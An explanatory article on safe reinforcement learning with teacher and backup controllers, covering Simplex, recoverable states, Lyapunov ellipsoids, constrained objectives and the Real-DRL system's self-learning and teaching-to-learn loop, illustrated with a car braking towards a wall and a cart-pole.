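# Safe Teachers for Reinforcement-Learning Students: Teaching-to-Learn, Self-Learning and Backup Control

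## Why a learning agent may need a teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The agent isn't told which actions are correct, so it tries many bad ones while it learns. In a board game or a simulator, these waste computing time, but on a physical machine some of them can break the machine or injure a bystander.

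One remedy is to pair the learner, or student, with a teacher, which can be a cautious controller, an existing policy or a person. The teacher gives advice or takes over when the learner nears danger, and the learner can learn from the teacher's actions as well as its own. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) built such a scheme for machines that learn while they operate, and called its two halves "self-learning" and "teaching-to-learn". The ideas it combines are decades older.

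### The basic terms

The example throughout is a car 100 metres from a wall. The car has to learn to drive fast towards the wall and stop close to it.

Once a second, the agent observes the *state*, s, which is the car's distance to the wall and its speed, and chooses an *action*, a, which is an amount of throttle or brake. The car moves to a new state, s′, and the agent receives a *reward*, r, a number given by a rule the designer fixed in advance. In this example, the car loses 1 point for every second it takes, 1 point for every metre of gap left when it stops, and 100 points if it hits the wall. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

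The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises the expected (average) return. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, later rewards and penalties count in full: a run that takes 12 seconds and stops 3 metres short scores −15, a cautious run that takes 20 seconds and stops 10 metres short scores −30, and a crash after 8 seconds scores −108. With γ = 0.9, the 100-point penalty for a crash ten seconds ahead counts as only about 35 points in the present decision (100 × 0.9¹⁰). A designer who picks a low discount factor therefore makes the agent give less weight to a distant crash.

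The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew these values exactly for the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. In practice it starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. Q-learning, a standard method, uses this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

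The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action a′ with the highest estimated value in the next state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

That formula does not depend on who chose the action a, so Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. If a driving instructor brakes and the system records the state, action, reward and next state, the student can use the record to update its own estimates. An *on-policy* method learns about the policy that is currently choosing the actions, so its calculation needs some correction to account for the instructor's braking. Much of what follows depends on this difference because a teacher's actions do not come from the student's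 policy.

Off-policy learners usually store past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer* and train on batches drawn from it. They can therefore use one second of hard-to-collect driving data in many updates.

For a car the action is a continuous quantity, and a search for the best value over every possible pedal position is awkward. *Actor-critic* methods avoid the search with two separate parts, nowadays usually neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how good the outcomes of that policy are. In the version that Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, describe, the critic learns a state value V(s), the expected return from state s, and after each step it computes an error:

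δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor shifts towards the action it has just tried when δ is positive, meaning that things went better than the critic had predicted, and away from it when δ is negative. Rosenstein and Barto point out that because the policy is separate from the critic, a supervisor's actions can serve as worked examples that correct the actor directly, even while the critic's estimates are still poor.

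### What exploration costs

An agent that always takes the best-looking action stops improving early. Once the car can stop 10 metres from the wall, it will never find out that 3 metres is possible unless it sometimes brakes later than seems best. Taking actions whose results the agent does not know is called *exploration*. The usual methods are crude. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best-looking action. With continuous controls, such as the car's pedal, it adds random noise to the chosen action. This randomness can help the car discover the shorter stop, but it can also make the car hit the wall.

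In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". Their standard example is a helicopter learning to hover, which can crash repeatedly under ε-greedy exploration. They had already argued in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that traditional exploration is of little use in dangerous tasks.

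Raising the penalty for crashing would not prevent the first crash. Suppose the estimates all start at zero, α is 0.5, and the car is one second from the wall, moving too fast for any action to save it. It tries full throttle and hits the wall. The value of full throttle in that state falls from 0 to about −50. With a penalty of 1,000 it would have fallen to about −500, but before the crash it was zero in either case. The penalty is also slow to affect the values of earlier states. The update for the state one second earlier uses the highest-valued action in the state where the crash became unavoidable, and coasting and braking still have a value of zero there because the car has never tried them. If these are the car's only three actions, it must hit the wall with each of them before the penalty moves back by a single step. A neural network generalises from a crash to similar states, which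 prevents some of these collisions, but it can do this only after the first crash.

García and Fernández argue that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, and that it cannot return from some bad states. They conclude that no learner in a high-risk environment can avoid such states altogether without some knowledge from outside its own trials.

Simulation is the common way round the problem, since simulated crashes do no harm. Rosenstein and Barto wrote that most large applications of their day used simulated systems because learning on real equipment is risky and takes time. But what an agent learns in simulation can transfer poorly to the real world. García and Fernández note that heavy optimisation in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, and Mao and colleagues cite freezing rain as a condition that is hard to simulate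 and hard to predict. A car that learned on simulated dry asphalt still has to explore when it learns to drive on a real wet road.

### Safe training and safe results

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers both *training-time safety*, which is safety while the student is still learning, and the safety of the finished policy. A student can achieve one without the other. A car may hit the wall five hundred times during training, which is acceptable in a simulator, and then drive flawlessly for years. It may also complete its training without crashing because a teacher braked for it each time, and then crash on the first day without the teacher.

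The survey sorts the methods into two branches, and they differ mainly in which of these goals they serve. Methods in the first branch change what the agent maximises. García and Fernández list four kinds:

- A *worst-case* criterion ranks policies by their worst outcome. In an example that they take from Matthias Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while another has 310 + 2γ in both. An ordinary agent prefers the first policy and a worst-case agent the second.
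- A *risk-sensitive* criterion weighs the return against some measure of risk, such as its variance or the probability of entering an error state.
- A *constrained* criterion maximises the return subject to a limit, for instance a cap on the variance.
- The remainder borrow measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

Variance can be a poor measure of danger. A car that hits the wall at the same speed every time has a return with no variance. The survey's more serious criticism here is that most of these methods aim for a safe policy at the end of learning, but keep visiting risky situations until they have estimated the new criterion well.

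Methods in the second branch keep the agent's goal the same but change how it explores. Some use a measure of risk to guide exploration, but the agent has to learn that measure too, so its early trials are still unprotected. Others use outside knowledge, which can be a starting point for the agent's estimates, a finite set of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during learning. Of these, only a teacher's advice is still available when the agent reaches a state that nobody foresaw.

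### What a teacher can do

A teacher can *demonstrate beforehand*. García and Fernández describe how Pieter Abbeel and colleagues taught a helicopter this way. A teacher flew the manoeuvres while the researchers recorded the states and actions. A program learned a model of the helicopter's dynamics from these records, and reinforcement learning then found a policy inside the model, which the researchers tested on the real helicopter. Learning from the records is safe because it happens offline, but the quality and coverage of the demonstrations limit the student. If the teacher never approached the wall at high speed, the records contain no example of what to do there, and a student that explores beyond the demonstrations will eventually reach such a state.

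A teacher can *advise during learning*. From here on, "advice" means actions that the teacher supplies, usually in limited number, to speed up learning. Either the student or the teacher can initiate it. In Jeffery Clouse's "ask for help" method (1997), the student asks when its estimates for all available actions are close together, on the theory that it then has no real preference. García and Fernández object that nearly all actions in a maze have similar true values, so close estimates are weak evidence that the student needs help. If a human teacher decides when to advise, that person has to watch the student constantly and may step in on one occasion but not on a very similar one.

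The third possibility is for the teacher to *take over*, meaning that the system executes the teacher's action instead of the student's for safety. The survey groups this with advice, but a teacher that takes over need not know how to do the task well. García and Fernández allow it to be a simple controller with no expertise, and for the car a device that can only brake would be enough. A teacher whose sole task is to keep the system safe, or to bring it back to safety, is a *backup controller*. It does, however, need enough time to act. García and Fernández found that most teacher-advice methods base their estimate of risk on the current state alone, which may leave too little time to react. A car at full speed can be unable to stop in time even when the wall is still many metres away.

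In Mao and colleagues' system, the student learns both when it is in control and when the teacher takes over. In *self-learning*, the student controls the machine alone within an inner region of states and learns from its own actions by trial and error. In *teaching-to-learn*, the teacher brings the machine back from the margin between that region and the safety limit, and the student learns from the teacher's recorded actions.

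### Where the idea comes from

Such schemes combine two lines of work. The first is giving advice to learning programs, an idea García and Fernández trace to John McCarthy in 1959. Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, brought it to reinforcement learning: a human teacher watched the learner through a simple interface and supplied an action, which the learner treated as the correct one for that state. Sheppard and Salzberg (1994), in *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms*, report that the teacher supplied actions when performance had failed to improve, so the purpose was more to help the learner progress than to protect it. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, also looked for ways to speed up reinforcement learning, which was slow. The second line comes from the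 engineering of reliable software. In 2001 Lui Sha, who later co-wrote Real-DRL, published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture it presents, Simplex, as one that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control system. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting: a fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a slow, verified program takes over if a check finds the result wrong or late. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the flight conditions that a simpler second controller, derived from the Boeing 747's, can handle.

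Clouse and Utgoff's learner improves with the teacher's help, but the teacher is a person watching a screen, who cannot guarantee safety. Simplex can guarantee safety, but it does not require its complex component to learn anything when the simple one takes over.

Rosenstein and Barto had combined teaching and protection well before Real-DRL. Their supervisor was a stable controller that moved a robot arm straight to its goal, reliably but with more effort than necessary. The arm received a weighted average of two actions, k times the student's plus (1 − k) times the supervisor's. The weight k began at zero and grew in states the arm had visited often, which gave the student more control there. They tried this on a real arm with seven joints in five runs of 120 trials. For the first 10 to 20 trials performance got worse, because the untrained student's near-zero commands weakened the supervisor's.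 After 60 trials the arm used significantly less effort than under the supervisor alone, and after 120 trials about 20 per cent less, although the average movement took slightly longer (4.34 seconds against 4.16).

Averaging the supervisor's and student's commands suits an arm that needs to move more efficiently better than it suits the car. If the supervisor brakes hard, the student accelerates and k is one half, the resulting command may not be enough to stop the car. Rosenstein and Barto also mention that a supervisor may override bad commands outright, which is how backup controllers help.

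## Which states are safe, and which can still be saved

A teacher that overrides the student needs a definition of danger that it can check while the machine is running. Researchers use several, and a policy can satisfy one while violating another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ones, most of which limit what may happen at each step, the expected total penalty for unsafe behavior over a run, or the probability of failure.

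### Limits, budgets and probabilities

Safety limits that hold at every step define a *safe set*, which contains all states that break none of them. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is above zero. Mao and colleagues write the safe set as a list of inequalities, −c < Cs < c. Each row of the matrix C picks out one quantity to restrict, such as a robot's heading or the slip of a tyre, and the matching entry of c gives its limit. The agent must maximise its return without leaving the set.

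A *constrained Markov decision process* is looser. At every step the agent receives a cost c as well as a reward r, and it looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all possible runs and d is the budget. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, use this form for lane changes on a motorway. Their cost is zero while the time gap to nearby vehicles stays above a threshold, and it rises towards 1 as the gap closes. Cumulative limits suit quantities that add up over a trip. The example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out.

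Many algorithms handle the budget with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which works as a price on cost. The agent maximises its return minus λ times its cost, and after each batch of runs the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the latest measured average cost and η is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. As Wachi and colleagues point out, if rewards and costs share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal is the sum of the two separate values, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. But the penalty weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so early exploration can still be hazardous, as Huang and colleagues warn.

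A budget does not rule out crashes after training either. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.05. A policy that crashes in 5 runs out of 100 meets the budget exactly, and if braking later earns more reward, the agent has a reason to use the whole budget. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, a crash after ten seconds counts as 0.35, so the same budget permits such crashes in about 14 per cent of runs.

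*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem with two actions to show the difference between limiting average damage and limiting damage in every run. Going left earns one point and does one unit of damage, after which the agent chooses again. Going right ends the run. If the average damage may not exceed 5, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is 5, but about one run in six does no damage and about one in six does ten units or more. To guarantee at most 5 units in every run, the agent has to keep count, go left five times and then go right.

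Averages can also hide a trained policy's bad runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes 40 test runs of one trained policy per task. Costs stayed near zero in the selected locomotion tasks, but in the navigation tasks, the runs with the highest costs accumulated violations over much of their length.

One can instead cap the probability of failure directly:

P(the system leaves the safe set at some point in the run) ≤ δ

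This is a *joint chance constraint*. It is hard to optimise, so researchers often replace it with a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues explain that this works because every failed run contains at least one unsafe step, so the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of failure. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps, without discounting, therefore guarantees that at most 1 per cent of runs fail. But the budget can be far too strict. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs, and spends 20 steps outside the safe set in each of those runs, has an expected count of 0.2, which is 20 times the budget.

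In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that can approximately maintain such a bound during training. At each update, the algorithm considers only steps that it estimates will keep the policy within the bound, and takes the one closest to the step that would most improve the return. They prove that if the first policy respects the bound, then with high probability no later policy exceeds it by more than a margin that depends on the estimation error. Policies trained this way worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although the implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

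Even a small failure probability adds up when a machine learns over many runs. With a 1 per cent chance of a crash per run, 500 runs produce five crashes on average, and the chance of no crashes is below 1 per cent. A backup controller also has to decide at a particular moment whether to brake, and it cannot do that from an average over runs. Real-DRL therefore uses the every-step limit.

### The point of no return

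A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall it has broken no limit, so it is still in the safe set, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even under full braking. If the teacher takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before braking begins, so the teacher needs 50 metres. Mao and colleagues attribute such delays in real machines to computation, communication, the interval between sensor readings and the response of the motors.

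A *recoverable state* is one from which the backup controller can keep the system in the safe set from then on. With the half-second delay, the car's state is recoverable if its distance to the wall is greater than 0.5v + v²/10. That is 15 metres at 10 m/s and 105 metres at 30 m/s, which is longer than the track. Whether a state is recoverable also depends on the controller and the road. On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, a car at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop even without a delay.

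A set of states is *invariant* under a controller if the system, once in the set, stays there while that controller is in charge. The recoverable states are invariant under the teacher, because if the car can still stop in time and the teacher brakes, it can still stop in time a moment later. The safe set as a whole is not invariant, because the car at 30 metres will leave it under any controller. A teacher that waits until the car reaches the edge of the safe set therefore takes over too late, so any rule for switching control has to take future states into account.

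Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, define the largest set in which any controller could enforce the limit. They start from a function h(s) that is positive when a state breaks the limit; for the car, h can be minus the distance to the wall. V(s) is then the worst value of h that will occur from s onwards under the best possible policy, and the limit is enforceable from s exactly if V(s) ≤ 0. For a single action a that leads to s′, the corresponding value is

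Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), V(s′) }

The car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with no delay. If it brakes at once, it stops 5 metres short of the wall, so the value is −5. If it coasts for one second first, it is 25 metres from the wall but still needs 40 metres to stop, so the value is +15. The state is recoverable, but only if the car brakes now. Li and colleagues train a neural network to estimate these values, so their policy has no guarantee of safety, and they judge how safe it is by testing it.

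Siemens researchers had drawn similar distinctions much earlier, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008). The paper calls a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow, *critical* if some policy can guarantee this but at least one available action would destroy the guarantee, and *safe* otherwise. At 20 m/s, the car is supercritical at 30 metres, critical at 45 and safe at 90. The paper's "safe" category is therefore much narrower than the safe set.

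Their method has two main parts. A *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed over to a backup policy. The agent explores only actions for which this estimate is acceptable. The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, and leads it back to a known, safe area. If a plant already has a cautious controller, that controller can do the job. Otherwise the agent can learn a backup policy by replacing the sum of future rewards with the worst one:

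Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max Q(s′, a′) ]

The agent also explores in levels, trying every action it considers safe in the states of one level before moving on to the states it discovered there.

Hans and colleagues tested this on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. The fuel setting f lies between 0 and 1 and can change by 0.05 per step. Strong humming is multiplied by 2f at each step. Suppose fuel is at 0.9 and humming at 1. Their equations give a current reward of about 3.2, well above the fatal threshold of −1. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, humming reaches 8.9 at the sixth step and the reward falls to about −1.7. An agent that judged danger by the current reward would recognize the danger at least six steps too late. With the safety function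 and a backup policy, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition.

### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the method of Hans and colleagues relies on a best estimate of how the system behaves and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. They start from an assumption behind most exploration methods, *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. A crashed helicopter violates it. They therefore require the agent to keep a way home. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone stops it at a random moment, the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. (Here a high δ means more safety, whereas in the chance constraint above δ was the permitted probability of failure.)

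The probability covers both chance events and the agent's ignorance of its surroundings. Suppose a robot has two equally likely maps of an area, one with the way back on the left and the other on the right. Each map has a return route, but the robot does not know which one to take. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with enough probability across all the maps the agent considers possible.

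They also argue that a list of safe states and actions is not always enough. If an action carries a small chance of ending in a trap, taking it once may be acceptable but repeating it a hundred times may not be, so safety depends on the whole policy. This matters less for the car, because its distance, speed and known brakes determine whether it can stop.

Finding the best δ-safe policy is hard because even deciding whether one exists is *NP-hard*. A fast general method for deciding this would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on yes-or-no variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map. To get home, the agent must pass through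 one of three places for each clause, and it can pass through a place only if that place's condition is true. Each assignment gives a possible map, so thirty variables give more than a billion, and the agent considers them all equally likely. Its chance of getting home is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a general method for deciding whether that chance is above zero would also solve 3SAT.

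They get around this by planning with the average of the possible worlds and subtracting a penalty wherever those worlds differ. This gives a lower bound on the true probability of return. A policy that keeps the bound above δ is therefore δ-safe, provided the agent's beliefs about the terrain are right, though some safe policies fail this test. The agent first computes the best way home from every state, then the most informative exploration that passes the test.

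In a simulation on two square kilometres of real Martian terrain, a rover that explored without regard for safety soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.98, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much. Caution helped it explore because the terrain contains traps. A rover that planned with the average map but without the penalty did as badly as one that ignored safety.

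### Ellipsoids as estimates

For the car, one line of algebra separates recoverable states from lost ones. A walking robot may have a dozen variables, and a grid with 100 values for each of them has 10²⁴ cells. Engineers often settle for a simple shape that fits inside the true set. A common choice is an ellipsoid, the states for which

V(s) = sᵀPs < 1

Here s is the vector of deviations from a target state, and the matrix P sets the size, proportions and tilt of the ellipsoid. Checking whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid takes a few multiplications.

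Take a car that has to stay in its lane. Let y be its distance from the centre line, with a limit of 1 metre either way, and w its sideways speed, with a limit of 2 m/s. The safe set is a rectangle, and the largest ellipse inside it is

V = y² + w²/4 < 1

At y = 0.8 and w = 0.4, V is 0.68, so the state is inside the ellipse. At y = 0.8 and w = 1.6, V is 1.28, so the state is outside even though it breaks neither limit. Mao and colleagues give a formula for P and prove that it produces the largest ellipsoid within the safe set. Real-DRL uses V(s) to measure how close the machine is to danger. The ellipse covers 79 per cent of the rectangle, but the corresponding ellipsoid covers only 31 per cent of a four-dimensional box and 0.03 per cent of a twelve-dimensional one.

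The ellipse fits inside the limits, but this P does not depend on how the car moves, so the states in the ellipse are recoverable only if some controller also keeps V from rising. If u is the car's sideways acceleration, V changes at the rate 2yw + wu/2. With the controller u = −4y − w, this rate becomes −w²/2, which is never positive. A car that starts inside the ellipse therefore stays inside, so the ellipse is invariant and all its states are recoverable.

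Control engineers call such a V a *Lyapunov function*. In 2003 Perkins and Barto proposed restricting a learning agent to actions that lower its value. Their guarantees hold however the agent picks among the permitted actions, even if it picks at random.

The controller in the lane example needs up to about 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If a slippery road allows only 2 m/s², the same argument covers only the states with V < 0.2, which reach no further than 45 centimetres from the centre line. A teacher using this estimate would take over from a car that was 60 centimetres off centre and not drifting, even though the car could easily steer back. The small estimate keeps the car safe, but it takes control from the student in states where the student could have kept learning.

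Hans and colleagues replaced the turbine's ready-made backup controller with one learned from a teacher's record of 324 transitions. The learned backup was weaker, so the safety function rejected actions "unnecessarily early" and the agent explored a smaller area. The loss was slight, because one of the two learning methods they tried still found the optimal policy from the smaller set of data. It could be greater for the car approaching the wall. If the teacher assumes braking of 2.5 m/s² when the car can manage 5, it takes over from a car at 20 m/s when the wall is still 80 metres away. The student then never gets to try braking at 50 metres, which it would need to do to learn a fast approach.

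## Self-learning and teaching-to-learn in Real-DRL

To decide whether the student or the teacher is in control, Real-DRL uses a fixed margin just inside the edge of the safe set.

### Two regions and a trigger

Mao and colleagues define the self-learning region with the same inequalities as the safe set, but multiply every limit by a number η between 0 and 1:

−ηc < Cs < ηc

The teaching region consists of the states that are in the safe set but outside the self-learning region.

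One test system is a simulated *cart-pole*, a standard exercise in which a cart on a track has to keep a pole balanced upright. Its state is the cart's position x and speed, and the pole's angle θ and rate of rotation. The controller pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second, with a force of up to 50 newtons. The cart has to stay within 1 metre of the middle of the track, and the pole within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical. With η = 0.7, the student is in control while the cart is within 0.7 metres and the pole within 0.7 radians (40 degrees).

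That gives the student 49 per cent of the safe combinations of position and angle. The share falls quickly as the number of limits grows. A simulated four-legged robot in the same paper has four limits and η = 0.6, so the student controls only 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent, of the safe combinations.

A larger η gives the student more room but leaves the teacher less distance in which to stop the machine. For example, the lane-keeping car has limits of 1 metre and 2 m/s. In the worst state of the self-learning region, it is η metres off centre and drifting outwards at 2η m/s. On a slippery road that allows 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, it drifts another (2η)²/(2 × 2) = η² metres before it stops, so it stays in its lane only if η + η² is less than 1. With η = 0.6 it stops 96 centimetres from the centre line, but with η = 0.7 it stops 1.19 metres away, outside the lane. If the road allows 4 m/s²,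 the car stays in its lane with η = 0.7.

Shrinking the limits therefore does not guarantee that every state in the self-learning region is recoverable. Recoverability depends on what the teacher can do, and Mao and colleagues' proof for their teacher relates η to the teacher's other settings.

Formally, the teacher takes over when the state was in the self-learning region at one step and is on its boundary at the next. A state sampled at intervals will rarely fall exactly on the boundary, so the published pseudocode only checks whether the new state is outside the region. The teacher would therefore take over if a cart drifted out to 0.8 metres, even if the student could have brought it back without breaking a safety limit.

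During a takeover, the teacher has to keep the machine in the safe set, use only actions the machine can carry out, and bring the state back to the self-learning region by the end. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a teacher that kept the machine safe without ever returning it to that region would stay in control, and the student could not practise the task.

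### One pass through the loop

Suppose the cart is 0.66 metres from the centre and rolling outwards. The student's actor network receives the state and outputs a force, which moves the cart to 0.69 metres. The cart is still inside the self-learning region, so the system computes the reward and stores the state, the student's action, the next state and the reward in a *self-learning buffer*. It then draws a batch of past steps to update the critic and the actor, and the student chooses its next action.

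The student's next force moves the cart to 0.72 metres. The new state is outside the region, so the teacher takes over. It uses the latest measurements to update its physical model of the cart, sets a target nearer the centre and computes a controller for reaching it. The target is the state at the takeover multiplied by χ. In the cart-pole tests χ is 0.3, so the target position is about 0.22 metres.

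The teacher applies a force. The system calculates the reward for this step too, but stores the record in a separate *teaching buffer*. The system then draws another batch and updates the student's networks, so the student keeps training while the teacher is in control. If the cart is still outside the self-learning region, the teacher acts again. As soon as the cart is back inside, say at 0.69 metres, the student regains control, even though the teacher's target is much further in.

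The step from 0.69 to 0.72 metres, which caused the takeover, enters neither buffer because the pseudocode stores a student's step only if it ends inside the self-learning region. The main text defines the self-learning data more broadly, as the data generated by the student's interactions with the machine while the student is active, which would include this step. If the program follows the pseudocode, the student trains on many rescues but never on the mistakes that made them necessary. An off-policy update directly corrects the values only of actions in the buffer, so the estimate for pushing outwards at 0.69 metres would change only through the network generalising from similar states and actions. Methods differ in whether they record such a step and how they label it.

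### How the student learns from a rescue

The same reward function scores the student's actions and the teacher's. In the cart-pole tests it is

r = sᵀMs − s′ᵀMs′ − 0.015a²

where a is the force and M is a fixed matrix. The quantity sᵀMs measures how far the system is from its goal, with the pole upright and the cart at rest in the middle of the track. The reward is therefore the progress made in one step, minus a charge for effort. If a push of 10 newtons lowers the measure from 28 to 26, it earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points, whoever chose it.

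This does not always favour the teacher. A push of 50 newtons reduces the reward by 37.5 points, so a forceful rescue can earn a negative reward at first and be worthwhile only because of later rewards. On the simulated robot, the reward also includes terms for progress towards the next waypoint and for power consumption. The teacher's only task is safety, so it does not optimise either term.

The update is the same for both buffers as well. Mao and colleagues allow any of several off-policy actor-critic algorithms. The one they used on their robots, *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), adapts Q-learning to continuous actions. For each stored step, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards

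r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the student's current policy would choose in the next state. As in Q-learning, it does not matter who chose the recorded action a. The actor then changes so as to raise Q(s, π(s)), the critic's estimate for the student's own choice.

The actor therefore moves towards the teacher's action only if the critic rates it above the student's own, whereas Clouse and Utgoff's learner copied its teacher. The actor can also move to a third action if the critic rates that higher still, so the student can become better than its teacher.

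It also makes the student depend on the critic in the teaching region, where every recorded action is the teacher's. If the critic overrates some untested force at 0.8 metres, the student cannot try it. The teacher is always in control there, so the mistake would show only after someone switched the teacher off.

### The earlier versions

Real-DRL grew out of three systems by an overlapping group of researchers. In the first, Phy-DRL, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did not use a separate teacher. They added a learned action to the action of a fixed controller:

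a = a_learned + Fs

They computed the matrix F from a simplified linear model, in which the next state is As + Ba. The network had to correct what this controller did badly. They also edited the networks to remove connections that contradict known physics. For example, if a car's throttle command should depend only on its forward speed and angular velocity, the edited network cannot make the command depend on the car's heading.

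The safety part of their reward was

r = (Gs)ᵀP(Gs) − s′ᵀPs′, with G = A + BF

Gs is the model's prediction of the next state if the fixed controller acts alone. The reward is positive when the real next state is closer to the goal than Gs, as measured by V(s) = sᵀPs. Cao and colleagues prove that a machine that starts inside the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 never leaves it if r is at least α − 1 at every step, where α is a number below 1 chosen in advance. They design F so that the reward's first term is at most αV(s). If α is 0.9, that term is at most 0.9 inside the ellipsoid. With a reward of at least −0.1, V(s′) is then at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the next state is inside too.

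The theorem applies to a policy that already earns enough reward at every step. Nothing ensures that an untrained network does so, and no backup controller takes over when it doesn't. Phy-DRL can therefore guarantee the safety of a finished policy that meets the condition, but not safety during training.

The second system added a backup controller. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, trained a Phy-DRL student in a simulator and let it continue learning on the machine itself. They used the ellipsoid to decide when the teacher should take over, which happened when V reached a threshold (0.65 on their robot). The teacher then kept control for a fixed number of steps (ten in that case), even if V had already fallen back below the threshold. Cao and colleagues say the fixed period brings the machine well inside the ellipsoid, which leaves the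 student more room for error, and produces more data on safe behaviour. Real-DRL's pseudocode drops the fixed period and returns control at once.

The system stored the teacher's action in place of the student's, after subtracting what the student's fixed controller would have supplied. If the teacher pushed with 12 newtons and the controller would have supplied 8, the system recorded 4 as the action that the network should have chosen. It kept all records in one buffer and sampled batches from it uniformly.

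In a cart-pole test, the researchers set the friction outside the range the student had trained on. They compared the full system with the pre-trained policy and with a student that kept learning without a teacher. After two more episodes of learning, only the full system kept the cart inside the ellipsoid from all three starting points. Its rewards also rose faster and more steadily than those of the student without a teacher. But that student lacked both the teacher's rescues and its data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

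Cai and colleagues built the third system for a simulated four-legged robot and added cameras and route planning. They replaced the ellipsoid in the trigger with a self-learning region, made by shrinking the safety limits with η = 0.7. The teacher again kept control for ten steps. The system stored the teacher's steps in the student's buffer with their own rewards, and training again sampled the buffer uniformly. Mao and colleagues later referred to this work as the *runtime learning machine* and grouped it with methods that treat the learner as a black box. That description is too narrow, because the student already trained on the teacher's actions.

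Real-DRL mainly added the second buffer and a rule for drawing from it. It also removed the need to pre-train the student, so a network that starts with random weights can learn on the machine from the first step, provided the teacher can handle the frequent takeovers.

### How much of each batch comes from the teacher

With uniform sampling, the teacher's share of a batch equals its share of the buffer. If the teacher has been in control for 1 per cent of the recorded steps, a batch of 512 contains about five of its samples. This share falls as the student improves and the teacher takes over less often. Mao and colleagues argue that uniform sampling neglects important data, since accidents with self-driving cars and similar systems often happen in rare, borderline situations.

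Their remedy, *safety-informed batch sampling*, sets the number of samples from the teaching buffer according to how close the machine is to danger at that moment:

n = min( N, ⌈N(ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉ )

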